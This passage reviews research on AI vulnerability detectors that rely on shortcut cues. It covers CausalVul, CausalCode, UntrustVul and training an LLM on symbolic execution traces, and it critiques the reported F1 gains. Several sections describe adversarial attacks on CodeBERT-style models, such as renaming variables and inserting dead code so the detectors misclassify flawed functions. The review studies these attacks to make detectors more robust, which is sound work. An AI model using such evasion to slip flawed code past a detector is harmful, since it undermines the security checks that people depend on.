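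The rewritten functions can contain obvious cues, too. Both flawed rewrites printed in the paper have a comment identifying the flaw, such as "Introduced vulnerability: accepting user input without validation". The paper describes no step that removes these comments. Testing the networks on flawed functions and repairs written only by people would show how much the networks depend on patterns in GPT-4o-mini's code.

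### Blocking named cues

Using twins doesn't require knowing which cues a model relies on, whereas causal training usually starts with a suspected cue and tries to stop the model from using it. *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection* (Rahman, Ceka and colleagues, 2023) presents CausalVul, a method for two such cues, variable names and library function names.

They first checked whether variable names affected the detectors' scores. Random renaming changed the scores little, so they chose new names that were common in training functions with the opposite label. CodeBERT gave one function with a memory leak a 95% probability of being vulnerable, but only 23% after they renamed `s`, `nbits` and `inverse` to `out1`, `dst0` and `out0`. In a second test, they inserted code that never runs, containing calls to library functions associated with the opposite label.

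The method treats names as a side effect of who wrote the code. If junior developers like the name `myvar` and also write more flaws, `myvar` will predict flaws without causing them. CausalVul tries to estimate what a detector would predict without that link:

1. A model such as CodeBERT converts a function x into a list of numbers, R, which can reflect both its logic and its names.
2. The method picks or constructs a partner function x′ that has the same label as x and shares its suspected cues. The first four of the model's twelve layers convert x′ into a second list, M.
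3. A small network learns to predict the label from R and M together. The partner shares the names but not the particular flaw, so the network should learn to get the influence of names from M.
4. For a new function, the method draws 40 random training functions, computes M for each, and averages the predictions.

As a formula, the last step is

P(vulnerable | do(x)) ≈ (1/40) × Σ P(vulnerable | R, Mᵢ)

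The notation do(x) means setting the code to x instead of observing it. If the probability is 90% with half of the random partners and 30% with the other half, the result is 60%. The function's own names then can't influence the result through M, but they still can through R. Rahman and colleagues assume that R also captures the real causes of flaws, but acknowledge that they aren't sure.

The table shows UniXcoder's F1 scores before and after CausalVul trains it to rely less on both cues. Devign is a collection of functions from QEMU and FFmpeg.

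| Test | Trained on Devign | Trained on Big-Vul |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code from the same collection | 0.64 → 0.66 | 0.39 → 0.40 |
| The same code with names and calls chosen to mislead | 0.22 → 0.31 | 0.05 → 0.10 |
| Code from the other collection | 0.10 → 0.12 | 0.07 → 0.18 |

The training helped in every row, but the misleading names and calls still greatly reduced performance. The "up to 100%" improvement the paper reports for altered Big-Vul code is the rise from 0.05 to 0.10.

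The results on the other collection are also weak. About 6% of Big-Vul's functions are labelled vulnerable, so flagging every function would score about 0.11, almost the same as the retrained model's 0.12. On Devign, where 53% are labelled vulnerable according to the paper, flagging every function would score about 0.69, far above the retrained model's 0.18. A model trained on Big-Vul probably flags too few functions on Devign, so some of its gain may come from flagging more functions rather than from better distinguishing vulnerable functions from safe ones.

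*A Causal Learning Framework for Enhancing Robustness of Source Code Models* (2025) takes a different route with a method called CausalCode. It adds altered training examples that break the link between a cue and the label. It also uses regularisation, as the correction for project bias did, to favour internal representations that stay the same when the cue changes. A common way to do this is to minimise

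prediction error + λ × (difference between the representations of the original and altered code)

where λ sets how heavily the difference counts. The framework isn't limited to flaw detection. With CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, it made models more robust than the best earlier methods did on four tasks: detecting defects, classifying what code does, translating it and repairing it. But robustness to deliberate changes doesn't guarantee accuracy on new projects.

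### Finding irrelevant lines first

CausalVul can block only cues that someone has already thought of. *UNTRUSTVUL* (Tung, Du and colleagues, 2025) extends CausalVul by first looking for correct "vulnerable" predictions that seem to depend on irrelevant lines.

The tool needs a weight for each line, which it gets from the detector's attention or another explanation method. Three small models then vote on whether each line looks like a known faulty one, after training on about 26,000 such lines. For the other lines, the tool checks whether they influence a suspicious-looking line, for instance by deciding whether it runs. It combines the results into a trust score:

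T = Σ (sᵢ + hᵢ) / (1 + dᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the weight of line i, dᵢ is the number of steps from line i to the nearest suspicious-looking line it influences, and hᵢ is the weight of that suspicious-looking line. For a line that looks suspicious itself, hᵢ and dᵢ are zero. Lines with no connection to a suspicious-looking line add nothing.

In one function, the flaw was an unsafe call to `fopen`, which opens a file. LineVul predicted with almost 100% confidence that the function was vulnerable, but gave the `fopen` line only 8% of the weight. The condition that determines whether that line runs received 6%. The score is therefore 0.08 + (0.06 + 0.08)/2 = 0.15. Two lines of an error message in a different branch together received 45% of the weight and added nothing to the score.

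Tung and colleagues count a verdict as untrustworthy if the highlighted lines and the faulty lines overlap by half or less. By this strict standard, 64 to 93% of the verdicts in their tests were untrustworthy. UntrustVul recognised these with F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.94, but always answering "untrustworthy" would score 0.95 if 90% of the verdicts were untrustworthy. The tool's ranking of verdicts is better evidence, since it placed a random trustworthy verdict above a random untrustworthy one 70 to 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the verdicts counted as untrustworthy may have had a better basis than the line weights suggest.

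For retraining, Tung and colleagues follow CausalVul but insert the irrelevant lines as code that never runs. They trained on Big-Vul and also tested on three other collections. The F1 scores for two of their three models were:

| Model | Test collection | Unmodified | CausalVul | UntrustVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | Big-Vul | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| | MegaVul | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| | SARD | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
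| | PrimeVul | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| GraphCodeBERT | Big-Vul | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| | MegaVul | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| | SARD | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| | PrimeVul | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

The paper reports that detection improved by 3% on Big-Vul and by 45% on MegaVul and SARD. Both figures are for F1 and appear to be the largest gains in percentage points. The 45% matches UniXcoder's rise from 0.14 to 0.59 on SARD, which the paper elsewhere gives as a relative gain of 321%. CausalVul alone reached 0.56 there, so UntrustVul added only 0.03. Its clearest contribution was on PrimeVul, where it added 0.06 to 0.09 to CausalVul's scores.

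### Training on what programs do

The methods described so far train detectors on labelled functions. Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues instead trained a language model on records of how programs run (*Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, May 2026).

Symbolic execution follows a program's possible paths with the input left unknown, whereas an ordinary run uses one particular input. At `if (n > 5)`, one path continues with the condition n > 5 and the other with n ≤ 5. If the program later reads outside an array on one of these paths, that path's conditions describe the inputs that cause the error.

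A trace lists the statements, the contents of memory, the conditions on the path and any error. In one training example, a program declares `int x;` and then tests whether `x` is 10 without giving it a value. The trace marks `x` as uninitialised, then records the test as an access to uninitialised memory and gives its exact position in the file. It ends with the label "manifest", which means the bug occurs on every feasible input.

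Bayer and colleagues ran the tool Soteria on about a million C files from GitHub and got roughly 34,000 usable traces. They kept the 3,208 with manifest bugs and trained Qwen3-8B to predict each next token in them. Training took about ten minutes on eight GPUs and required no human labelling.

They tested the model on 500 programs from the software-verification competition that Sultan and colleagues also used, 100 for each of five properties. Half of the programs in each group violate the property. The researchers removed all comments, since a model might find the answer in them. The table compares the model before and after training, with reasoning mode turned on in both cases.

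| Property | Example of a violation | Violations detected | Sound programs confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Reading outside an array | 24.5% → 47.0% | 95.5% → 79.5% |
| No overflow | A signed integer too large for its type | 44.5% → 66.0% | 79.0% → 71.0% |
| Termination | A loop that can run forever | 82.5% → 94.5% | 94.5% → 83.0% |
| Reachability | A call to a forbidden error function | 43.5% → 60.0% | 81.5% → 80.5% |
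| No data races | Two threads changing the same memory at once | 45.0% → 69.0% | 76.5% → 76.0% |
| All | | 48.0% → 67.3% | 85.4% → 78.0% |

In the paper's main result, the trained model detects violations 17.9 points better than the untrained model with reasoning off (49.4%). With reasoning on for both models, the gain is 19.3 points. Detection also improved for termination, reachability and data races, which Soteria doesn't check, so the model seems to have learned more than how to recognise particular bugs.

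One test program searches an array `A` with positions 0 to 1023, where `N` is 1,024:

```
for (i = 0; A[i] != 0; i++) { if (i >= N) break; }
```

If no element is zero, `i` reaches 1,024 and the loop reads `A[1024]` before the check stops it. The untrained model classified the program as safe because the array was on the stack, without determining the possible values of `i`. It was wrong in all eight runs, while the trained model detected the error in all four of its runs.

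Every training trace ended in a bug, so the model could also have learned to report bugs more often. That may explain most of the change with reasoning off, where detection rose by 7.3 points but the share of sound programs that the model confirmed fell by 10.7 points. With reasoning on, the gain was much larger than the loss, and average accuracy rose from 66.7% to 72.7%.

Training on more C code doesn't explain the improvement. With reasoning off, detection fell from 49.4% to 40.2% after training on the same 3,208 files without their traces, and to 39.9% after training on all the traces. The best results came from traces that kept Soteria's HTML tags. With plain-text traces and reasoning on, the model detected only 33.2% of violations and often gave no usable answer.

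The trained Qwen model still did worse on longer programs. It detected 91.7% of violations in programs of up to 25 lines and 57.1% in those of 101 to 200 lines, compared with 80.8% and 30.4% for the untrained version. Bayer and colleagues also tested 14 untrained models with reasoning mostly switched off. Mistral Large 3 detected 50.2% of all violations but only 12.5% of those in programs of more than 100 lines, although it confirmed 98.5% of the sound programs of that length. A model that nearly always answered "no violation" would produce the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model, detected 92.0% of all violations and 82.8% of those in programs of more than 100 lines.

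Claude Opus 4.7 classified 1,069 missed violations and attributed 44% to an overlooked case and 27% to models that found the bug but dismissed it, so most don't look like simple keyword errors. For example, Devstral 2 worked out that a program writes 41 bytes into a 40-byte structure, then called this acceptable. But written explanations don't always show what determined an answer. The researchers didn't test the trained model with misleading comments or names, so the gain in accuracy is only indirect evidence that the model relies less on shortcuts.

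### What each method must know in advance

The methods differ in how much somebody has to know about the flaws and the cues before training begins.

| Method | Required in advance | Not required |
|---|---|---|
| VISION | Labels, and a reliable way to add or remove the flaw | The cue |
| CausalVul | Labels, and the suspected cue | The location of the flaw |
| UntrustVul | Labels, and many known faulty lines | The cue |
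| Symbolic execution traces | A tool that can prove some bugs in the language | Labels, and the cue |

CausalCode depends on knowing which changes to make to its extra examples. Wrong labels are a problem for every method that needs labels. If a function is mistakenly labelled vulnerable, its "repaired" version teaches the model a distinction that doesn't exist.

### Other shortcuts and accuracy on ordinary code

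Removing one shortcut can leave others in place. Suppose a project's name prefixes predict the right label for 90% of the training functions, and its indentation does for 85%. If researchers randomise the names, a model can still reach 85% from indentation alone. CausalVul doesn't address layout, which accounted for most of the losses that Imgrund and colleagues found. Deleting comments from the input and fine-tuning on neutral names have the same limitation. Twins remove every cue that both versions share, but any trace of the editing process can become a new shortcut.

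CausalVul's scores on ordinary code stayed level or rose by up to 0.05, except for one fall of 0.01, although blocking cues might be expected to lower accuracy where they still help. Rahman and colleagues were surprised and concluded that the models had learned more about the real causes of flaws. However, CausalVul also adds a small network and averages 40 predictions, and either change might improve a detector by itself. Training the same system with randomly chosen partners would help to separate these effects.

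Ordinary code could be a bigger problem for VISION because the flaw is rare there. The 60/40 network detected 99.7% of flawed functions and falsely flagged about 4% of sound ones. In the PrimeVul data that Egea and colleagues started from, only 471 of 14,944 functions had the flaw. At the same rates, the network would produce about 590 false alarms and 470 correct detections.

The model trained on traces confirmed fewer sound programs mainly because it often ran out of tokens before giving a verdict. When it did finish, it judged 90.8% of sound programs correctly, compared with 91.2% for the untrained model with reasoning off. This comparison may favor the trained model, because the programs it didn't finish were probably harder. Tripling the token limit raised overall accuracy by only 1.8 points, and the model still gave no verdict on at least a tenth of the programs.
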